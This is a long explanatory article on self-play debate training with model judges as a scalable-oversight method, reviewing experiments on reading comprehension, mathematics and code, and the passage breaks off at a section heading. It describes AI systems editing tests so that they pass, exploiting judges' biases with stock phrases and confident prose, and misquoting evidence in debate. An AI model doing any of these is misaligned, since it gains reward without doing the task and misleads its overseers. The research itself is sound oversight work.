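# Self-play debate training with model judges, and whether its gains reach questions without an answer key

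## What is self-play debate training, and what is it supposed to achieve?

Self-play debate training trains a language model by having two copies of it argue over a question in front of a judge. The judge picks a winner, and training makes the model more likely to argue the way the winner did. The judge is usually a weaker language model whose weights stay fixed. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, with a human judge in mind, as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them.

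Experiments with language models followed years later, mostly on reading comprehension, mathematics and code. Researchers scored the results against an answer key, a set of known correct answers that neither the debaters nor the judge saw. Many of the questions people want to use debate for, most clearly philosophical ones, have no answer key.

### Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor

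In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output is scored with a number called the reward, and the model's weights are updated to make highly rewarded outputs more probable. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on where the reward comes from. For some tasks, a computer can calculate the reward by comparing a final answer with an answer key or by running a program's tests. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count such rewards among the main causes of recent progress in AI. But models trained this way can still learn reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the task. For example, models trained to write software sometimes edit the tests so that they always pass.

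Li and colleagues also give an example of a task that no mechanical check covers, in which a developer asks an AI agent to carry out a research project in quantitative social science. The instructions are short, the project involves dozens of defensible choices, and some rules go unstated, such as the rule against computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. An expert who received only the finished paper would struggle to tell whether the agent had followed the rules. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) separates the problem of training a model to do what its trainers cannot do themselves from the problem of checking afterwards that it has learned to do it. Researchers call the two problems together scalable oversight.

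A cheap response is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another language model judges each output and its score is the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think RLAIF could become a dominant way to train models on tasks without known answers, because one judge can grade almost anything. But a model judge makes systematic errors, and a long training run in effect searches for outputs that exploit them. For example, the model will learn to write confidently if the judge tends to believe confident prose.

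Judge hacking means learning to win the judge's approval through its errors rather than by being right. The danger applies to human judges as well as model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to people, whose prior beliefs and biases a capable model could learn to exploit.

### The 2018 proposal

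Irving and his co-authors ordered tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks for the model to imitate. A person cannot perform others, such as a backflip by an oddly jointed robot, but can recognise when they are done well. In still harder tasks, the person cannot tell a good result from a bad one because the flaw is too subtle to notice unaided. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be mistaken, so someone has to respond to it, and that response needs a response in turn. In debate, this exchange continues until it reaches something the person can judge.

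Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. After training, the debate is no longer necessary because a user can ask a question and take the model's opening answer.

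Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which seems better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the debater whose turn it is sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. A full comparison of the two places would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one path through it, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If Alice had later switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she should have lost, because switching would have conceded that Bali beat her first answer. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice can't evaluate a professional's move but can count the score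 at the end, so a single game between two strong players is evidence about the opening.

Whether Alaska beats Bali for this traveller is an unverifiable question, meaning that it has no answer key or mechanical test, although some claims made along the way, such as the one about the passport service, are easy to check. The only standard in the example is the judge's own ranking after hearing the arguments. The case for debate uses this standard to argue that if the judge can rank any two destinations correctly, Bob can defeat any second-best proposal by naming a better one, so Alice's only safe opening is the best destination. This argument depends heavily on the judge ranking correctly, but a debater could win the same verdict either by giving the judge missing facts or by talking the judge into wanting a different kind of holiday.

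The paper's one reported experiment did have an answer key. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels that the debaters took turns revealing. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. With pixels chosen in debate, the honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% when it did not. A search program chose the moves, so the experiment tested the game but not whether trained models would learn to play it honestly.

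### The bet on refutation

The argument for debate training depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, a debater who lies will lose to an equally able opponent who exposes the lie. Training should then settle at an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, and both tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

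In self-play, a model debates a copy of itself. This keeps the debaters roughly matched in skill, so neither can win by telling lies that the other is too weak to refute. As one side improves, the other faces a harder task, which pushes it to improve too. The original debate rules also let each debater choose its answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

Yet the reward depends on the judge's verdict and contains no term for truth. If some appeal works on the judge regardless of who is right, training will reinforce it as readily as a good argument. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training a very capable system to be maximally convincing sounds much like training it to deceive. They argued that an obvious fix, rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, would make things worse because the two could agree on a consistent lie. They also described a cycle in which both debaters become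 honest, lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer meet any, and then face an opponent that can once again win by lying.

Amodei and Irving, in the post that accompanied OpenAI's paper *AI safety via debate* (2018), compared the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury and warned that human judges might believe what they want to believe. Another proposal, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), questioned whether telling the truth is still easier than lying when statements are no longer easy to fact-check, which is the doubt that matters most for questions without an answer key. Theorists studying debates that recursively break a claim into smaller ones later proved that honesty wins under stated assumptions about the judge, but experiments are needed to test whether a particular judge meets those assumptions.

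### One training step

In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for example, the task is a competition-style mathematics problem. One copy of the model, the proposer, reasons in private and then writes out a solution. A second copy, the critic, which has the same weights but a different prompt, reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique within a word limit. A smaller, frozen model reads the problem, solution and critique and decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct.

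The researchers sample the judge's verdict eight times and average the votes. If six of the eight favour the proposer, its reward *r* is 0.75 and the critic's reward, 1 − *r*, is 0.25. The 2018 paper uses zero-sum scores, *a* and −*a*, but these differ only in scale, since in both versions one side gains whatever the other loses.

The training program samples several responses from the same point in a debate, plays each out to a verdict, and shifts the model's weights towards the responses that earned higher rewards. None of these steps uses the answer key. Suppose the program samples four critiques of the same solution, and the proposer's rewards are 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The critic's rewards are then 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the fourth critique becomes more probable, whether or not the mistake it alleges is real. About half of each batch trains the model as proposer and half as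 critic, and both halves change the same weights.

Other experiments assign the debaters' positions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first increase in a judge's accuracy from training debaters to win. In its experiments, one copy of the model argued for the correct answer to a reading question and the other for a wrong one, and each copy's reward was the judge's confidence in its side. This setup is convenient to run, but the debaters can't choose their sides, and one of them always has to defend a false answer.

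To test whether the opponent contributes anything, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge unopposed. This baseline comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an experiment in which the lone expert argued for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. Many of the human judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles the everyday situation in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Plain RLAIF also has a single speaker, but the model picks its own answer. RLVR, in which the answer key sets the reward, provides an approximate ceiling on the model's performance.

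Full training runs are expensive, so some researchers use best-of-N instead, sampling N outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest. This imitates the pressure of training without changing the model's weights. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) calculates the effect exactly. Suppose 50 answers are ranked by the judge's score from 1 (lowest) to 50 (highest). If *n* answers are drawn at random with replacement, the answer ranked *k* is selected with probability (*k*/50)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/50)ⁿ. The top-ranked answer therefore has a 2% chance of selection with one draw and about 18% with ten. The same method can select critiques, by keeping the one that lowers the proposer's score the most. Because the model doesn't learn during best-of-N, the method cannot show a trick being learned on one question and reused on the next.

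### Debate without a judge

Self-play debate training is different from cooperative "multi-agent debate", which dates from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds, and usually choose the final answer by majority vote. No judge picks a winner, and no model is rewarded for finding another's mistakes. The aim is typically to get a better answer to the question at hand, without training the models.

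The evidence for this cooperative version is discouraging. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small models and found that discussion beat a single model by 3 to 7 percentage points where there was room to improve. But it had no advantage over a majority vote among nine independent answers, which generates about as much text, and it processed 3.4 times as many tokens. *Debate or Vote* (2025) offers an explanation by proving that, in its model of the process, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from one round to the next, so most of the improvement comes from the vote. Developers can also train models on cooperative discussions, but *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) measures agreement by the share of agents that converge on the majority answer, so a group with a shared misconception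 scores well. None of this is evidence for or against debate before a judge, which depends on giving debaters an incentive to refute each other.

### Judge accuracy and answer accuracy

Experiments on judged debate report two measures of success: judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's verdict matches the answer key, and answer accuracy, which is how often the trained model's own answer does. When debaters are assigned positions, as in the experiment of Arnesen and colleagues, only judge accuracy can be measured, because the debaters do not choose what to defend. Arcadia Alignment treats answer accuracy as the final measure for training, which makes sense if people will use the trained model without running a debate each time.

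The two can move in opposite directions. The invented figures below describe a proposer that answers 100 questions before training and after two training runs.

| | Correct answers | Correct answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers the judge accepts | Answer accuracy | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 50 | 10 | 60% | 80% |
| After run A | 75 | 40 | 3 | 75% | 62% |
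| After run B | 50 | 47 | 5 | 50% | 92% |

In run A, the critic has learned to attack every solution aggressively, and the judge now rejects 35 of the 75 correct ones. The proposer still improves because the judge accepts more than half of the correct solutions but only 12% of the wrong ones, so correct solutions earn more reward on average. In run B, the proposer has shifted to short, simple solutions. It makes more mistakes, but they are easy to spot, so the judge appears very accurate even though the model is getting worse.

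Computing either percentage requires the answer key. A developer without one would see only how often the judge accepted the proposer's answer, which is 60 times in 100 before training, 43 after run A and 52 after run B. By that measure, run A looks worse than run B, even though only run A improved the model's answers.

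## Did training debaters to win make a weaker judge more accurate?

Before Arnesen and colleagues reported their result in 2024, one other project had trained language models to debate as a way of supervising them. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training copies of Anthropic's model Claude 2 to argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judge, also a version of Claude 2, could not read. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so here each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other side's. Its reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the opposing answer. If the judge scored answer A two points above answer B, the argument for A earned +2 and the argument for B earned −2.

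The debaters' Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against one another, rose through training. But Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between those ratings and the judge's accuracy, and suspected that the models of the time were too weak to show one. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, but during those steps Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the answer key. A second judge, trained on the same questions but shown only the questions and options, stayed at about 67%, so the main judge was getting better at reading arguments and not just at guessing. A developer without an answer key could not train a judge this way. In early runs without judge training, the debaters picked up a stock phrase that the judge favored, conceding that the right answer might look correct "at first glance" before arguing for the wrong one.

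That left open whether training the debaters alone, against a judge that never changes, would make the judge more accurate.

### Questions about a story the judge cannot read

Both projects took their questions from *QuALITY*, a reading-comprehension dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) designed to be hard to answer by skimming. Freelance writers wrote four-option questions about texts of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). About three-quarters of the texts were short stories, mainly science fiction. For each question, five readers had 45 seconds to search the text and answer, while others read the whole text with no time limit. A question went into the hard subset if most of the timed readers got it wrong and the untimed readers agreed on an answer. This subset holds 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. The untimed readers also marked the most tempting wrong option, the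 "best distractor". Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to new readers with no time limit, and these readers' majority answer matched the key on 89.1% of the hard questions in the sample.

Arnesen and colleagues used only hard questions. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other the best distractor, so a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Both debaters could read the story. The judge saw only what they wrote, but a program checked each passage they quoted and labelled it genuine or invalid.

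Each debate had two turns. Both debaters wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then read both openings and wrote a second speech. The judge read all four speeches, with the debaters in random order, then named a winner and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%.

The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, a small open model with eight billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models. The judge was "weaker" only in that it could not read the story. It was otherwise much more capable than the debaters, whereas debate is meant to help a judge assess models more capable than itself.

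### Why the judge needed training too

Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned the judge, training it further on a small set of examples, then kept it frozen while the debaters trained. They fine-tuned it partly to improve its calibration. A calibrated judge is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, but GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. This was a problem because the judge's confidence would serve as the debaters' reward, and a judge that is nearly always sure gives almost the same reward to a good speech and a slightly better one.

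GPT-4-Turbo also agreed too readily with a lone consultant, siding with it 72% of the time even before the consultant was trained to persuade it. The consultant defended the correct answer only half the time, so a judge that agrees with it 72 times in 100 must accept at least 22 wrong answers, and its accuracy cannot exceed 78%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) reported an even higher rate in an earlier experiment with debaters that had no debate training. Its GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which by the same arithmetic limits accuracy to about 60%. Comparing debate with such a weak baseline would make debate look good whatever its merits.

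The fine-tuning data consisted of 851 debates and 760 consultancies from earlier experiments, each labelled with a human judge's verdict and confidence. The judge therefore learned to imitate people, who were wrong in roughly one case in ten, rather than to match the answer key. Its confidence was best calibrated when the researchers used the probability it assigned to each debater's name instead of the percentage it wrote. For consultancies, its instructions also explained that the consultant would be defending a wrong answer half the time and that it should trust only verified quotations, which made consultancy a harder baseline to beat. A developer could collect human verdicts for questions that have no key, but nobody would know whether nine in ten of them were right.

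### Training the debaters

Llama-3-8B was a poor debater at first. In one sample debate, it greets the "esteemed judge, and fellow debaters", then argues at length without quoting the story. Arnesen and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. They used 2,574 debate speeches, 564 by people and the rest by GPT-4-Turbo, and mixed in general instructions and answers to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

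The debaters then trained through self-play. The training program picked one side of a debate as the target and sampled two opening speeches for it and one for the opponent. Each of the target's openings started a branch in which the target wrote two versions of its second speech, so the judge had four complete debates to score. The reward for a second speech was the judge's confidence in the target's side at the end of that debate, and the reward for an opening was the average confidence across its branch. For example, if the judge's confidence was 0.9 and 0.7 in the first opening's two debates and 0.65 and 0.55 in the second's, the openings received rewards of 0.8 and 0.6.

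This gave three pairs of speeches, each pair written for the same side at the same point in the debate. The program then repeated the process with the other side as the target, for a total of 7,512 pairs over 1,252 questions. The rewards did not depend on the answer key, although the key had been used to choose the two answers the debaters defended.

The researchers adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO) to learn from these pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Developers had usually trained a separate model to predict people's preferences, then used its predictions to train the language model with reinforcement learning. DPO changes the language model's probabilities directly, which is simpler and more stable.

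Write π(*y*) for the probability that the model in training gives to speech *y* after a particular prompt, and π₀(*y*) for the probability under a frozen reference copy from before this stage. For two speeches *y*₁ and *y*₂, the quantity

*m* = log(π(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₁)) − log(π(*y*₂)/π₀(*y*₂))

measures how far training has shifted the model towards *y*₁ and away from *y*₂. It starts at zero. DPO converts it into a probability,

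*Q* = σ(β*m*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)),

which can be read as the strength of the model's own preference for *y*₁. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how strongly a shift away from the reference copy counts, so with a larger β a smaller shift produces the same *Q*. If a person preferred *y*₁, standard DPO minimises the loss −log *Q*, which keeps falling as *Q* approaches 1.

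Standard DPO uses only the fact that one speech beat the other, whereas the judge's confidence also shows by how much. Arnesen and colleagues therefore replaced the all-or-nothing label with a target preference,

*P* = σ(γ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two rewards and γ is a scaling constant, set to 7 for debate. The loss becomes

*L* = −*P* log *Q* − (1 − *P*) log(1 − *Q*) − απ(*y*_w).

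The first two terms together are the cross-entropy between *P* and *Q*, which is lowest when the model's preference *Q* equals the target *P*. In the last term, *y*_w is the speech with the higher reward and α is a small weight, 0.005. This term raises the probability of the better speech itself, because the first two terms depend only on how the speeches compare. (The formula printed in the paper has a plus sign before this term, but minimising that would lower the better speech's probability, contrary to the stated purpose.)

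For the two openings above, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, the target is σ(7 × 0.2) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80. The researchers set β to 0.5, so *Q* reaches 0.80 when *m* is 2.8. The model's odds of producing the first opening over the second are then e^2.8 times those of the reference copy, or about 16 times. The cross-entropy is at its minimum there, so training doesn't push the odds any higher. Standard DPO would treat the first opening simply as the winner and keep raising the odds. If the rewards had been 0.62 and 0.60, the target would have been only 0.53 and the model would hardly have changed, which is sensible when the judge can barely tell the speeches apart.

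Arnesen and colleagues also tried using the logarithm or the log-odds of the judge's confidence as the reward. Both versions beat a standard DPO model in about 70% of debates but lost narrowly to the version that used the unmodified confidence, which the researchers adopted. They ran the procedure twice. In the second round, the model from the first round generated new debates, and the researchers started again from the supervised model and trained it on the pairs from both rounds.

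### The judge's accuracy rose by four points

Arnesen and colleagues measured debating skill by having versions of the model saved at different points in training debate one another on 433 questions not used in training. Every pair debated each question twice, swapping sides the second time. The version trained only to imitate transcripts had a 31% chance of beating an average opponent from this group. The fully trained version had a 67% chance, and it beat the imitation-only version 82.5% of the time.

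Each version of the debater argued against a copy of itself in the debates used to measure judge accuracy. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the imitation-only ones, or about 17 more questions out of 433. If training had made no difference, the chance of seeing an effect this strong would have been below one in a million. Self-play training also made the debater defending the wrong answer more persuasive, so accuracy could rise only if the debater defending the right answer improved more.

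A tiny p-value is stronger evidence against luck in the choice of questions than against luck in the training run. But the researchers trained a separate model for single-turn debates, and the judge's accuracy again rose with the debaters' skill.

Judge accuracy rose with debater skill on both easier and harder questions. Arnesen and colleagues roughly measured difficulty by asking the imitation-only debater which answer it would rather defend. It chose the right answer on 66% of questions, and the 34% it got wrong counted as harder. Across all versions of the debaters, the judge was right on 65.7% of the harder questions. If the judge had simply been picking the side the debaters found more plausible, it should have done worse than chance on those questions.

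### What an opponent adds

The researchers trained consultants with almost the same procedure as the debaters. Over training, the share of consultancies in which the judge accepted the consultant's answer rose from 36% to about half, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

But single consultancy, in which the judge reads one consultant's defense of one answer, differs from debate in several ways. To separate the effects of these differences, Arnesen and colleagues added two more baselines that used the same trained consultants and changed only what the judge read.

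In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores a separate consultancy for each answer, and the researchers average the results. Suppose the judge gives answer A 70% after hearing A's consultant, and answer B 60% after hearing B's, which leaves 40% for A. In single consultancy, the judge would accept both answers, and one of them must be wrong. Averaging gives A a probability of (70% + 40%)/2 = 55%, so the judge picks A. The gap between single and ensembled consultancy shows how much the judge gains when its decision uses a case for each answer, even if it never compares them directly.

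In double consultancy, the judge sees both consultants' speeches at once, so its advantage over ensembled consultancy comes from comparing them directly. The consultants still never see each other's speeches and were never rewarded in training for beating an opponent, so any remaining gap between double consultancy and debate must come from those two differences.

| Format | What the judge reads | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
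|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer, scored separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers, side by side | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers, each side having read the other's opening | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These averages cover all the saved versions of each model. Debate beats single consultancy by 9 points. Double consultancy beats single consultancy by 7, even though its two sides don't respond to each other. Debate's advantage over double consultancy is nearly all on the harder questions, where it is 3.7 points.

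Judge accuracy showed a clear trend with the debaters' skill, but Arnesen and colleagues found no relationship with the consultants' skill that they could distinguish from noise in any of the three forms of consultancy. In the one-turn experiments, consultancy showed a weak upward trend that chance could easily explain. This contrast suggests that the trends in debate and consultancy differ, but it doesn't establish that they do.

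### Little sign of refutation

The original case for debate depends on debaters refuting each other, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected the judge's decisions. Double consultancy, which allows no refutation, did almost as well as debate. The judge was also just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side can reply, as after two-turn debates. Either the debaters' rebuttals were poor or the judge got nothing from them.

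The one-turn experiments also help explain why debate still came out ahead. With only one turn, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, who sees two speeches, each written without sight of the other. The only difference is whether training rewarded the speakers for beating an opponent or for persuading the judge alone. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half, it was more accurate with every version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants, and the differences were statistically significant except in comparisons with the final consultant. So the opponent seems to have mattered by changing what the model learned in training, rather than by rebutting its arguments in front of the judge.

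The debaters learned to quote more. The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than those of the imitation-only model. The consultant's contained 70% fewer, although the amount of quoting varied so much between speeches that the drop was barely significant. The consultant also became repetitive, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that a bare assertion looks worse beside an opponent's speech full of evidence. If repetition or confident assertion works equally well for true and false answers, a model that learns it will win more often without helping the judge.

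The researchers also tested whether the trained models could persuade an unmodified version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained against. Debaters that won more often before the original judge also won more often before GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so much of what they had learned was probably specific to the original judge. The debaters' result is encouraging, but GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o come from the same developer and may well share weaknesses, so the debaters could have won before both judges by exploiting those weaknesses.

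### A debate about Mrs. Perkins

One of the published transcripts shows how far the trained debaters were from the ideal. The question was how many times Mrs. Perkins, an old woman, runs into the actress Darling Toujours in a story about space pirates. One debater had to argue for "Twice" and the other for "Once".

The debater for "Twice" opened well, with two quotations. In one, Mrs. Perkins opens the door to Darling's suite and steps inside. In the other, Darling and a companion sit down across from her in a lounge. The second clearly shows a meeting, but the first shows only that Mrs. Perkins entered the suite. The obvious reply is to ask whether Darling was there, but the debater for "Once" never did. In its second speech, it instead claimed that only Darling and her companion met in the lounge, but the sentence it quoted as support describes the two of them sitting down opposite Mrs.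 Perkins.

Training to win had produced cleaner quotations, but the imitation-only model had given a better rebuttal on this question. Its debater for "Once" pointed out that Mrs. Perkins spends part of the story disguised as Darling, which is at least relevant to whether the two were together.

The second speeches then become repetitive. The debater for "Twice" offers no new quotation. It states three times that the correct answer is "Twice" and keeps repeating that its opponent has no evidence until the speech hits the length limit in mid-sentence. The debater for "Once" ends the same way. Repetition also occurred in consultancy. In one of the sample consultancies, the trained consultant's second speech is a copy of its first.

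In a transcript about a marriage proposal, one debater falsely claims that a line its opponent quoted does not appear in the story, then quotes the same line as the true wording. The program had labeled the quotation as verified both times. A judge that paid attention to the labels would recognize the false claim, but there would be no labels on a question with no text to check quotations against.

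### One kind of task

Arnesen and colleagues listed several reasons for caution. A stronger debater might learn to make arguments too long and tangled for the judge to refute. Debaters who know more than the judge because they have read a story may also be a poor model of debaters who reason better than the judge, which is the gap future supervisors will face. Some of debate's advantage may come just from giving the judge evidence it lacks, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe of experiments with hidden texts in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

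Michael, one of the experiment's three authors, described another limitation in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The experiments had made the supervisor more accurate, but the eventual goal is to train models that are themselves more accurate.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) again has debaters argue over QuALITY stories that the judge cannot see, but most of the later work used other tasks. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and logic puzzles, where the judge sees everything the debaters see. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics, where they could measure answer accuracy as well as the judge's performance.

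## Does debate help when the judge can see everything the debaters see?

In the experiments of Arnesen and colleagues, the debaters could read the story and the judge could not, which researchers call information asymmetry. The judge may have improved because the debaters reasoned better, or simply because they quoted the sentences that settled the question. The difference matters for philosophy, where a judge can usually see the whole argument and the hard part is finding what is wrong with it.

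### Quoting a hidden text

The earliest experiments on QuALITY questions used people as writers and judges, and debate did not help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. The 194 judges could open the story for only 90 seconds. They did better when they also saw short passages the writers had picked, but adding the writers' arguments brought no further improvement.

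Those writers had not replied to each other, so the same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges who read both rounds chose the right answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and the selected passages. This difference could easily be chance.

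Debate began to help once the judge could not open the story at all. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, researchers at New York University recruited 19 people, most of them from the university's debate team. Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared (78% for debate, 80% for consultancy).

The human debates worked even though the judge had seen only 3.5% of the story by the end of an average debate, compared with 5.8% in consultancy. The choice of passages seems to have mattered more than the amount. A consultant defending a wrong answer can leave out the sentence that contradicts it, but an opponent in a debate has a strong reason to quote that sentence.

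Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got the same benefit from model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They made GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive with best-of-N, in which a second copy of the model stood in for the judge and chose the most convincing of 16 versions of each speech.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
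| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Across 20 versions of the debaters, the more persuasive ones led judges to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led them to less accurate ones. This result encouraged researchers to train debaters to win.

But Khan and colleagues also varied what the debaters could write, and the results favour the simpler explanation. The model judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could argue but had no verified quotations. Allowing arguments mainly helped the debater with the wrong answer. The human judges also seem to have depended on quotations, since 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on them. When human judges were wrong, it was most often because the honest debater had picked poor quotes.

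Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to debates in which the debaters can show verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot and the judge couldn't tell. GPT-4-Turbo also answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story itself, far more than after any debate. So in these experiments, debate worked mainly by having two debaters with opposite interests search the text for the judge. That is useful when the evidence is too long for the judge to read, but it offers little to a judge who can already see all of it.

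### Taking the hidden text away

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind then had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate questions from nine datasets before four different judges. In three datasets, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

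When the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat both consultancy and the judge's unaided guess for every judge except the smallest. A judge that could read the article did even better.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy, but it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. On the text-only questions, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the smallest judge, did worse with a debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. More persuasive debaters raised the judge's accuracy on the hidden-article questions, but on the other questions the debaters differed little in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy barely changed.

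Since a consultant with an assigned answer is easy to beat, Kenton and colleagues also tested a model arguing for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text-only questions, where nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84% of the time. When it argued unopposed, the judge usually accepted its answer, right or wrong. When a second copy argued the other side, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Adding the opponent left overall accuracy about the same for the strongest judge and lowered it for weaker ones.

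That tradeoff could still be worthwhile for training, because a judge that accepts whatever answers the model already gives will reinforce its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges were unused to judging, since developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly. That may be true, but their experiment didn't test it.

### Code and logic puzzles in full view

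Elasky and colleagues studied the question again in May 2026 with harder tasks and newer models. They used 976 competitive-programming problems from the CodeContests+ dataset, where hidden tests decide whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. The judge always saw the full problem and the proposed answer.

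The proposer wrote its own solution, and the critic, a copy of the same model, decided whether to agree with it, so neither was assigned a position to defend. Both then made two rounds of speeches. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended the same solution without a critic, which is close to plain RLAIF.

Most of the proposed answers were right, which makes accuracy a poor score for the judge. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 80% accurate and useless. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on wrong answers and right answers and averages the two scores. For wrong answers the score is

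F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *m* + *f*),

where *c* is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, *m* the number it mistakenly accepts, and *f* the number of right answers it mistakenly rejects. For right answers, *c* counts those the judge accepts, *m* those it rejects, and *f* the wrong answers it accepts. The judge that accepts everything scores 0 on wrong answers and 0.89 on right ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

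Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five debater-judge pairings and made no detectable difference for the other two. The gain for one of the three, the larger Qwen pairing, fell to 7 points under a simpler judge prompt.

With the larger Qwen pairing, the gain came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong programs. Of every 100 programs the proposer wrote, about 74 were right and 26 wrong. The judge accepted 16 of the wrong programs after consultancy and 9 after debate, and it rejected three or four of the right ones in both conditions. Its F1 therefore rose from about 0.52 to 0.75 on wrong answers, but only from 0.88 to 0.92 on right answers. Its accuracy rose by about 7 points.

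The pattern was similar in the other two successful pairings, where the judge made fewer mistakes mainly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. This improvement is more useful for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for bad work, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward it had earned.

### A critic worth listening to and a judge that checks

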